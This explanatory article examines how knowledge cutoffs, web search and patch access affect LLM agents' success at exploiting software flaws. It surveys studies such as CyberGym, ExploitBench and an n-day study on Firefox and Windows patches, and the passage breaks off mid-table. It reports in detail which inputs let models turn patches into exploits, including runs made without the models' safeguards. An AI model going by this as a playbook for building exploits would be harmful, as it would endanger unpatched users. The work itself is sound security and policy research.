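# How knowledge cutoffs and live tool access affect the use of AI models in cyberattacks

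## Knowledge cutoffs, live tools and the life of a software flaw

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, including working computer code. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Live tool access is a model's ability to reach current web pages or other networked systems while it works. Both matter in computer security because many attacks rely on flaws that became public only days or weeks earlier, too recently to be in the training data of any available model. Anyone who wants to limit the help that models give to attackers needs to know how much of it comes from recent information and how much from the model's own skill, because controls on one may do little about the other.

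### Why a model's knowledge stops, and where

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and developers mostly leave them unchanged after release. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the prohibitive cost of retraining a large model often enough to keep up with sources that change every day. Smaller updates risk "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material damages what the model had already learned (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, *LLMLagBench*, 2025).

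Several months also pass between a model's cutoff and its release. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists both dates for five commercial models, and the gaps range from just over three months to more than seven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a model that came out on 3 September. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a June 2026 cutoff for all four current models, so a customer who uses the newest in early December is working with knowledge at least five months old.

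A model's knowledge is also uneven in ways that a single cutoff date doesn't show. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes it as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche, and an individual software flaw is often all three. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists a "training data cutoff" beside it. Both dates are in June 2026 for that model, while for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 they are February and July 2025 respectively. The developers of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested don't state a cutoff date.

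Cheng and colleagues introduced the idea that a model's real cutoff might differ from its stated one. They defined the effective cutoff for a given source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To find it, they collected monthly snapshots of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them, a score of how badly the model predicts a passage. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. Models trained on a dataset called the Pile matched March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. RedPajamas matched 2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023.

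Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes. New web crawls include many old pages, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajamas data were versions from before 2023. The software that removes duplicates also missed near-identical copies, so old versions went into training several times.

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which commercial providers seldom give. Later tests therefore use questions about dated facts to find the month in which a model's answers get worse. Li and colleagues use 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month. Pęzik and colleagues use 1,713 questions drawn from news reports. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether a model can recall a financial outcome from the date alone. Qian, Wang and colleagues ask about 2,226 American economic facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026).

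| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | *HindsightBench* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
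| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | *HindsightBench* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |

*HindsightBench* found an earlier boundary than the stated one for five of the seven models with an official date, while Li and colleagues found a later one for two OpenAI models. This is partly because they define the boundary differently. Li and colleagues use the first month in which accuracy has settled at its lower level, and *HindsightBench* uses the last month in which recall is still above a threshold, so Li and colleagues' method will tend to give later dates. The two results for Claude Haiku 4.5 also need not conflict, because the boundary ranged from July 2024 to April 2025 when Li and colleagues resampled their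 questions.

Subject matter seems to have a larger effect. The two dates for Llama 3.3 are more than two years apart, and the obvious difference is that one test covered news and the other covered economic figures. A model can also have more than one cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse after February 2023 and collapsed after December 2024, which they think may reflect separate phases of training. The wording of a question also matters. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, found that most models that had learned the new map still answered from the old one unless the question mentioned the reform.

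Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the boundary that Pęzik and colleagues measured. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave correct answers for 61% of the facts that it labelled as unknown.

None of these tests covers software flaws, and a cutoff date estimated from share prices is not a reliable guide to what a model has learned from security advisories. The stated cutoff can, however, be wrong by a similar amount. A model may have information about a flaw that became public a few months after its stated cutoff, and nothing useful about one that became public a year before it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as a strict upper bound, since most providers do not change a model's parameters after release. The one exception it gives is the system prompt, the standing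 instructions that a provider places before every conversation, which can contain later facts.

### How new information reaches a model

New information gets into a model's work by retraining, by text that the user supplies, or by retrieval.

Retraining puts the information into the model's parameters. It requires access to those parameters, so only the developer can do it or, for an open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded it. The result is in practice a new model, and because months pass between a model's cutoff and its release, retraining is too slow for a flaw disclosed last week.

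Text supplied by the user stays in the model's input for the length of the task. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts about 555,000 words at once, enough for an advisory, a code change and much of the surrounding program. The model needs no network connection to use this text. In experiments at Anthropic for *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave each model the material from a patch but no internet access.

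In retrieval, software searches or browses for text outside the model and adds it to the input. OpenAI offers web search and file search to bridge the gap between the training cutoff and current events. Pęzik and colleagues point out, however, that a model with a search tool may fail to detect that a question depends on recent facts, or may get incomplete results. *HindsightBench* reports that several 2026 services turn on retrieval or other tools by default, so retrieval may be active even when nobody has asked for it.

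A model handles text in its input in much the same way whether a user pasted it or a search tool fetched it. The source still matters a great deal to regulators and providers. A provider can filter or log what its own search tool returns, but rules for that tool don't cover text that users paste in.

### Reading and acting

People say that a model "has internet access" when they mean either of two quite different things. It may be able to read: to look up advisories, code changes and documentation. Or it may be able to act: to find other systems on the network and contact them. An attack on someone else's computer needs action at some point, though not necessarily by the model. Xiao and colleagues make a similar division when they note that a real campaign involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as well as writing the exploit in the first place. (An exploit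 is a program or input that uses a flaw to gain access or control.)

Someone can study a patch from text without contacting any target. Contacting a target requires a network connection but no recent information. These activities are also controlled separately. Anthropic's documentation treats web search and code execution as separate tools, and an administrator can disable web search, which removes a source of text. Whether a program written by the model can reach another machine depends on the network rules of the computer that runs it. Blocking outgoing connections prevents contact but leaves the model everything it learned in training and everything in its input.

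### One flaw from discovery to repair

How much there is to read about a flaw depends on the stage it has reached. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, divides a flaw's life into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A flaw in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages can illustrate these stages.

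A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it privately to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The report goes into a restricted ticket, where even a good search tool cannot find it. Mozilla's engineers confirm the flaw and write a fix. Because Firefox is open-source software, the fix appears in a public code repository before users receive the version that contains it. The median gap was 19 days for the flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied. Comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw by showing what the programmers had to change. The most informative document about the flaw is therefore public from the day the fix enters the repository, although no advisory has announced it.

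The release, the advisory and the public CVE entry come next. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number and a short description. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish the records, "ideally as part of the initial Public Disclosure". The CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* explains that a number can exist earlier in a reserved record, which does not yet describe the flaw.

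Somebody may then produce a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw can be triggered, usually by causing a crash. A proof of concept is not yet an exploit, and the difference is important when interpreting test results. If an attacker builds a working exploit, every copy of Firefox without the update is a possible target. The flaw is removed from each system only when the patch is installed there. The time between the release of the fix and its installation on a given system is called the patch window. Firefox downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart, whereas industrial controllers and medical devices often wait for a fixed maintenance period.

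The timing is slightly different for commercial software without public source code. Microsoft releases most Windows patches on the second Tuesday of each month and publishes a short advisory describing each flaw at the same time.

CERT/CC warns that the phases may occur out of order or recur, and the most important case is an attack that precedes the patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of such attacks in 2025, defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available, and counts 90 in that year. In one of the larger cases, an extortion group had begun breaking into customers' installations of Oracle E-Business Suite, a package of business software, by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle released a patch.

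An n-day is a flaw that has been disclosed or patched but is still present on systems that nobody has updated. A zero-day can become an n-day, as the Oracle flaws did once the patch was out. Xiao and colleagues use "zero-day" slightly differently, to mean a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. Google's definition is easier to apply to recorded attacks, because a patch has a publication date, while it is often unclear when a company learned of a flaw.

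For a zero-day there is usually no patch, advisory or catalogue entry to retrieve, but an attacker may still have information that isn't public. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products. Search engines don't carry that material, so controls on search would not affect attackers' access to it.

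### Three claims that need separating

Arguments for restricting what models can look up tend to run three claims together.

Attacks don't always require fresh public information, because zero-day attacks happen without it. This information is more likely to be needed for n-days, where attackers often learn of the flaw from its disclosure or patch. Even then, a sufficiently able model might find the same flaw by studying the software itself.

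Another claim is that fresh information adds more than capability does. Testing it means comparing the change in success rate when the same model receives information about the flaw with the change when a stronger model receives the same information. The answer will depend on which models and documents are compared, because a weak model might be unable to use a patch at all and a very strong one might hardly need the advisory.

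Finally, even if fresh information turns out to have a large effect, it does not follow that controlling its supply reduces harm more than controlling models does. A supply control has to keep the information from attackers who have other ways to get it, without keeping it from defenders, who read the same advisories to find out which patches to install.

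## Varying the information: tests with and without a description of the flaw

Testing whether fresh information adds more than capability does requires at least four success rates. A researcher gives a weaker and a stronger model the same flaws, and runs each model once with information about the flaw and once without it.

### Two models, two levels of information

Write S(model, information) for the share of flaws on which a model succeeds with a given amount of information. An information effect belongs to one model:

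S(model, with) − S(model, without)

A capability effect belongs to one level of information:

S(strong, information) − S(weak, information)

So the grid contains two information effects and two capability effects, and the members of each pair need not agree. The interaction measures how far apart they are:

[S(strong, with) − S(strong, without)] − [S(weak, with) − S(weak, without)]

Regrouping the four terms gives the capability effect with information minus the capability effect without it, so the interaction is the same number whichever way one calculates it. If it is close to zero, information and ability contribute separately, and it makes sense to say how many points each adds. If it is large and positive, success mostly requires both. An attacker who lost either would lose most of the success, so there is no good way to say which contributed more.

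Studies that vary only the model or only the information can measure only one of the two effects. Xiao and colleagues, for example, gave every model the same patch material, so their study measures the effect of model capability but not the effect of having that material.

### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues published an early test with roughly this design in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* ("one-day" is their word for an n-day). GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is dated, but the test is a simple example to work through. They reproduced 15 known flaws in a closed test environment. The flaws were in open-source websites, Python packages and software for managing containers. Fourteen had CVE entries and one came from an academic paper.

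Ten models worked on the flaws as agents, meaning that a small program let each model issue commands, read the results and continue. A flaw counted as exploited if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Model | With the CVE description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models | 0 of 15 each | not run |

GPT-4's success rate was 87% with the description and 7% without it, an information effect of 80 percentage points. Fang and colleagues did not test the weaker models without the description because those models had already failed with it. It seems safe to assume they would have failed without it too, which makes their information effect zero. The interaction between capability and information is then 80 points, the same as GPT-4's information effect. The capability effect, which is GPT-4's lead over the weaker models,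 is 87 points with the description and 7 without.

The description therefore helped only models above some threshold of ability, and GPT-4's extra ability helped it little without the description. People have cited the fall from 87% to 7% as evidence that information is what matters, but one could equally cite the zeros in the same table as evidence that the model is what matters.

Fifteen flaws is a small sample. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, is about 60 to 98% for 13 of 15 and about 0 to 32% for 1 of 15. The intervals don't overlap, so the description (or something that came with it) almost certainly helped, but the true effect could be much smaller than 80 points. A result of 0 of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. These intervals also assume a random sample of flaws, whereas Fang and colleagues kept the ones they could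 reproduce. The 13 of 15 result allowed GPT-4 five tries at each flaw, and it succeeded on 40% of individual tries.

Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. This suggests that the description did more than tell the agent which flaw to look for. The agent also took fewer actions on average without the description (21.3, compared with 24.3 with it), and it tended to pick one type of attack and stay with it.

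### What else the agent could read

Ten days after the paper appeared, the security specialist Chris Rohlf suggested instead that GPT-4 had fetched and assembled other people's exploits. GPT-4's cutoff was 6 November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after it, so GPT-4 could not simply have recalled those from its training data. But the agent could search the web. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the flaws (a separate count from the 11 above). Most were only a few lines long, and the official database entries for the flaws linked to them. He also gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain.

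The paper supports his account of the set-up. Fang and colleagues list web search results among the agent's tools, describe the second condition only as the same agent without the CVE description, and don't mention switching search off in either condition. Search was therefore probably available in both. But the description also tells the agent what to search for, guidance it mostly lacks otherwise, so the 80-point difference may reflect both the description and everything it led the agent to find.

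Rohlf showed that the agent could have found exploits online, but not that it did, and he tried only one flaw by hand. Nobody outside the project can check whether it did, because Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and did not publish the agent's code or output. Still, Rohlf seems right that the study does not establish that GPT-4 could write an exploit from a description alone.

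Even if the objection is right, the capability threshold remains. The nine weaker models ran in the same framework and exploited nothing, so even copying a public exploit took more ability than they had. The objection also makes fresh information look more important, because an exploit posted last week is fresh information too, and more useful than a CVE entry.

The group does not appear to have answered Rohlf directly. Its next study, however, closed off the route he had pointed to. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, collected 14 web flaws, all published after GPT-4's cutoff, and checked by hand that the agents did not look them up. The "zero-day" of the title means only that the agent received no description, which *AutoPentest* (2025) notes is an unusual use of the term: all 14 flaws were in the CVE catalogue. (*AutoPentest*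 also quotes a success rate of 53% on 15 flaws, which comes from an earlier version of the study.)

The new system was a team of GPT-4 agents made up of a planner, a manager and six specialists, most of which handled one kind of web flaw each. It exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries and succeeded on 18% of individual tries. Zhu and colleagues report that, over five tries, a single agent with the description did up to 1.8 times as well as the team, and the team did 2.0 times as well as a single agent without the description. Those ratios would fit 11 of 14 flaws for the single agent with the description, 6 for the team and 3 for the single agent without it.

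If that reconstruction is right, having the description raised a single GPT-4 agent's success rate by about 57 percentage points, and web search played no part, at least in the team's results. Organising the same model into a team recovered three of the eight successes lost without the description. So part of the apparent need for information can be a need for a better way of looking for flaws.

Each specialist on the team did receive five or six documents about its own kind of flaw, which the researchers had gathered from the web. Removing these documents lowered the five-try success rate by 20% and cut the single-try rate by more than half. The documents were about general types of flaw and need not have been recent, so a control aimed at new disclosures would not have covered them.

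Without descriptions, the team cost $24.40 per successful exploit, compared with $8.80 for the agent with descriptions in the 2024 study. The sets of flaws differ, so the ratio of 2.8 is only a rough guide to how much money a description saves.

Zhu and colleagues also tried other models in the team. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B exploited none of the flaws, though Llama refused to take part in 31% of cases, and those refusals reflect safeguards rather than ability. Using OpenAI's o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering, did not improve the results.

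### Where a flaw is and when it became public

Two of the flaws the team failed to exploit depended on addresses within the application that were hard or impossible to discover from the website itself. The single agent that received descriptions also received the vulnerable addresses. This suggests that a description helps mainly because it gives the flaw's location, rather than because it is recent.

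The clearest evidence comes from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test built from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. The agent has to write a proof of concept that crashes the program before the fix but not after it. The median program has 387,491 lines of code in 1,117 files, and the median fix changes seven lines in one file. The median description gives the flaw's approximate location, type and cause in 24 words. These descriptions remove most of the searching, and they do so equally well for old and new flaws.

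If descriptions helped because they gave the model new information, they should help most with flaws from after its cutoff, since it may already have read about older ones. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 allow a rough check.

| Flaws disclosed | Number | Success without description | Success with description | Information effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4.1's cutoff | 1,365 | about 48 (3.5%) | 133 (9.7%) | 6 points |
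| After GPT-4.1's cutoff | 142 | 5 (3.5%) | 8 (5.6%) | 2 points |

(The 48 follows from the overall rate of 3.5% that Wang and colleagues report.) The description helped no more with the newer flaws than with the older ones. Three extra successes could easily be chance, so these results can't rule out that a description helps more with newer flaws, but they show no sign of it. GPT-4.1 had probably seen many of the older disclosures in training, but this didn't visibly help it when it worked without a description.

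Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *CyberGym-E2E*, a successor from the same Berkeley group, which tested stronger models without giving them a description of the flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the flaws disclosed before its cutoff and 18.8% of those disclosed after it. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% and 13.0%, a wider gap but not a statistically significant one.

Recency still matters to an attacker, because many systems lack the fix for a flaw that became public last week and no model can have learned its location in training. But in an interview with Gregory (2024) about the 87% result, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology said that "one-day" could cover anything from flaws similar to older ones to something totally new. A model may handle the similar flaws with what it learned years ago, once it knows where to look.

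The importance of knowing a flaw's location came up again in the debate over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with examples of old flaws the model had discovered. The security company AISLE tested small, cheap models on some of this work, and many people took the results to mean that such models were just as good. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* argues that AISLE had not shown that anyone could find the same flaws by running a cheap open-weight model on a large codebase.

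### Different tests, different effects

A description of the flaw raised GPT-4's success rate by 80 percentage points in one study but raised the newer GPT-4.1's by only about 6 in another, so neither figure should be treated as a constant. The gap is probably due to the difficulty of the tasks. Many of the web flaws in the 2024 study took only a few lines to exploit. In CyberGym, the agent must build an input file that a large C or C++ program will accept and that then reaches the faulty code. For most of these flaws, GPT-4.1 wasn't yet capable enough to do this even with a description.

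More detailed information moved more of the flaws within its reach. CyberGym has four levels:

| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the fix | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus the description | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a record of the crash with function names and line numbers | higher than level 1 |
| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the fixed code | higher than level 1 |

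Wang and colleagues write that the crash record and the patch "greatly" raised success compared with the description alone. The crash record contains almost no information about the flaw except where the program crashed.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which companies had paid rewards. Given three attempts, the best agent at finding and exploiting a flaw unaided succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and the best agent at exploiting a flaw from its details succeeded in 67.5%. The 55-point gap does not measure the effect of information on a single model, because these were different agents and the exploitation task also supplied a checking program and whatever else the exploit required. Across all eight agents, however, success rose with information, and the agents differed more from one another when they had a lot of it than when they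 had little. In terms of the two-by-two design, this is a positive interaction like the one in the 2024 study, except that here the weaker models scored well above zero.

An agent can also do better without the description. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent designs running on OpenAI's GPT-4o against 40 critical flaws in web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. According to the results section, the agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the official description and up to 25% with it, though the introduction gives 13% for the setting with the description. One of the three, AutoGPT, did better without the description. In that setting it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described, and CVE-Bench counts any attack that achieves one of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator, by whatever route.

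Kang (2025), in a talk also titled *CVE-Bench*, put the agents' success rate at 10 to 15% and said that earlier test sets had been too unrepresentative to support higher figures for real-world flaws. He also worked on the 2024 study, so this is about the closest the group has come to conceding part of the criticism. However, his point was about the choice of flaws, while Rohlf's main criticism was about search.

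AutoGPT's result raises the question of whether an attacker needs a specific flaw. Someone trying to break into one particular company can use any flaw that works, but someone attacking every system that hasn't installed last week's update needs the flaw that update fixed. A description helps the second attacker much more, and a test that accepts any flaw will understate how much.

### Has the effect shrunk as models improved?

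Models have improved greatly at tests that include a description of the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result without extended reasoning in the original CyberGym study, at 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% with high reasoning effort on a subset of 300 flaws. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions traces this figure to Anthropic's report on the model, which covered all 1,507 flaws with one try each. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that several companies have since passed 90%, and adds that errors in the test make small differences between scores that high hard to interpret.

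At level 1, Mythos Preview therefore scores about 74 points higher than GPT-4.1. This capability effect is more than ten times the information effect, the gain GPT-4.1 gets from the same description. Better agent software and larger budgets may explain some of the gap. Contamination could too, since all of these flaws were public a year or more before the newest models came out. Vals AI now tests models on flaws collected after CyberGym's, which should help show whether contamination played a part. CyberGym also requires only a crash, not a working exploit as *ExploitGym* does.

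None of this shows whether the information effect has shrunk, because measuring that requires scores for the same models without the description. Wang and colleagues' public leaderboard ranks only level 1 results, and according to depthfirst, most companies still publish only those.

CyberGym-E2E is the best substitute. It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects and has two settings. In one, the agent receives only the code and has to find a flaw, trigger a crash and write a patch that leaves the program's other functions working. In the other, it receives an input that triggers the flaw and the crash record, and only has to write the patch. The second setting gives the agent much more than a description, and the end product is a patch instead of an attack. But Shi and colleagues ran both settings on two generations of models from three companies, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per flaw, and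 they recorded separately whether the agent had fixed the original flaw or a different one.

| Model | Patched, given the crash | Found and patched any flaw | Found and patched the original flaw | Gap for any flaw | Gap for the original flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 63 points | 75 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 46 points | 68 points |
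| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 20.7% | 6.5% | 38 points | 52 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 21 points | 65 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% | 55 points | 73 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 39 points | 63 points |

When any flaw counts, the gap narrowed by 16 or 17 points for all three companies. When only the original flaw counts, it narrowed by 6 points for Claude and 10 for Gemini but widened by 13 for OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.4 had become much better at using the information. On this evidence, newer models depend much less on being told about a flaw when any flaw will do, but only slightly less, if at all, when someone wants a particular one.

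Both gaps come with qualifications. The older models worked on an initial set of 615 flaws and the newer ones on all 920. Nobody asked the agents to find the original flaw in particular, so an agent that found a different one had no reason to continue. The results for the original flaw therefore probably understate what the models could do. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for as many flaws as possible, which would presumably raise those results.

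Results also depend on the budget. With no cost limit, Claude Opus 4.6 found and patched some flaw in 62.6% of cases, up from 37.9% with a limit, and the original flaw in 26.2%, up from 15.7%. A description reduces the searching a model has to do, but an attacker with enough money can pay for that searching instead.

*ZeroDayBench* (Lau, Sloot, Raj and colleagues, 2026) perhaps best separates ability from information. The researchers moved 22 known flaws from their original programs into different ones, so that neither memory nor a web search should reveal where they are. The models were tested at five levels of information, from none to full guidance on the repair (Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not reliably find and patch the flaws on their own. The best of them passed 14.4% of the time at the lowest level, according to Paper Notes' summary.

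Stronger models arrived within weeks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, when directed by a user, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The report doesn't count failures, so it doesn't supply the missing success rate, but GPT-4 did nothing comparable. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who predicted in April 2026 that a large share of important flaw-finding would soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days.

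If Ptacek is right, the information effect should keep falling towards zero when the task is to find any flaw in open-source software. It is less likely to disappear when the task is to find a particular flaw, because a large program contains many, and a model that can find several of them still can't identify which one the maintainers announced last week or which one the target has failed to patch.

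## Varying the model: tests that give every model the same patch

For an attacker who needs one particular flaw, the patch is usually the best source of information. In 2026 several research groups gave different models the same patch, or similar details of a flaw, and compared the results. These tests measure how much a model's capability matters when information is plentiful.

### 39 patches and no internet connection

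For their n-day study, published in June 2026, Xiao and colleagues chose 18 security patches to Firefox and 21 to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They tested Anthropic's models without the usual safeguards.

The Firefox patches all fixed the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and they reached users in February and March 2026. For each patch, a model received the change to the source code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues removed the test that Mozilla's engineers wrote to check the fix and withheld the advisory and the original bug report. The model had a command line and a text editor but no internet access.

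Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The models received the compiled files from before and after the patch, a reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's advisory. An attacker could have had all of this on the day of the patch. The 21 flaws date from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the test, so no model should have learned about them in training. Xiao and colleagues don't say that the Firefox flaws also came after the cutoffs.

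A proof of concept counted if it caused a crash through the flaw in question. An exploit had to do more. On Firefox it had to read a secret file that code from a web page should never reach, and on Windows it had to turn a limited user account into full control of the machine. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The results for the two best models were:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | Capability effect |
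|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox proof of concept | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 points |
| Firefox exploit | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 33 points |
| Windows proof of concept | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 14 points |
| Windows exploit | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 38 points |

The older Opus 4.5 produced proofs of concept for only 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws, 67 percentage points behind Mythos Preview, which had the same information. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit each, and the other two models built none. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced 13 proofs of concept. Only Mythos Preview built a full Windows exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

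The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview is at least twice as wide for exploits as for proofs of concept. This makes sense because, to cause a crash, a model mainly has to find and reach the faulty code, and the patch largely shows where that is. Turning a crash into control of the machine takes further work that the patch doesn't show. With so few flaws, luck could have affected any one row of the table. But Mythos Preview built 16 exploits from the 39 patches and Opus 4.8 built 2, and equally able models would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 10,000.

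Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In a separate run of 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, it produced a proof of concept on every attempt for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for one.

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. It produced the 18 Windows proofs of concept within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage charges. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. In its advisories, Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14.

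### What the n-day study leaves open

The Windows results show that a knowledge cutoff gives little protection once somebody gives the model the patch. The models didn't need a live connection, because the researchers had collected the files beforehand. Microsoft posts its patched files in a public catalogue, so an attacker could download them with an ordinary browser and give them to a model that has no search tool. Preparing the reconstructed code and the list of changes took about two hours of computing for the whole set.

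Xiao and colleagues never ran the models without the patch, so it is harder to say how much the models needed it. They needed some new information to identify the flaw Microsoft had just fixed, because the old version of Windows couldn't show which one it was. But Mythos Preview might have found some of the same flaws, or others just as useful to an attacker, from the old version alone, so the results don't show that all eight exploits depended on the patch.

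The study also has no condition with web search. Search might have added little because the files were already so complete, or it might have helped the weaker models a good deal if security researchers had already published analyses of the same flaws. That comparison would be the most useful one for deciding whether to restrict search tools.

### Where models with the same patch part ways

A test from outside Anthropic shows the same widening gap in more detail. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine models a short description and the patch for each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. They recorded 16 steps on the way to an exploit and grouped them into five stages. Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 rounds of reasoning and action per run. Chrome's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from flaws in V8, stayed on.

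The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which five of the models reached each stage.

| Model | Ran the patched code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran code of its own choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
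| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model, even the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could use the patch to find the right code, but the gaps between models grew at later stages. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tied at the first stage, then Mythos Preview led by 24 points at the second and 54 at the third. The measured effect of model capability therefore depends heavily on what the researchers count as success. A test that requires only a crash will make models look more alike than one that requires an exploit.

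The software around the model made some difference. When Lee and Brumley replaced their own agent program with OpenAI's, GPT-5.5 completed an exploit for one flaw, far short of Mythos Preview's 18.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one case where published exploits don't seem to explain the lead either. A web search would have turned up the known exploits for that flaw, but they worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan the model used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

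ExploitBench no longer separates the best models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of the original score may have come from flaws the model had seen in training, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Starting from a crash

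*ExploitGym* (May 2026) is much larger and starts at a later stage of exploit development. Its 898 cases come from open-source programs (520), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193). In each case, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and a working proof of concept, and has two hours to turn these into an exploit. The researchers withheld the patch by default. They also allowed network connections only to sites that supply standard software packages, so the models could not search the web.

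| Model | Exploited the given flaw | Gained the same access by any route | Exploited the given flaw with standard protections on |
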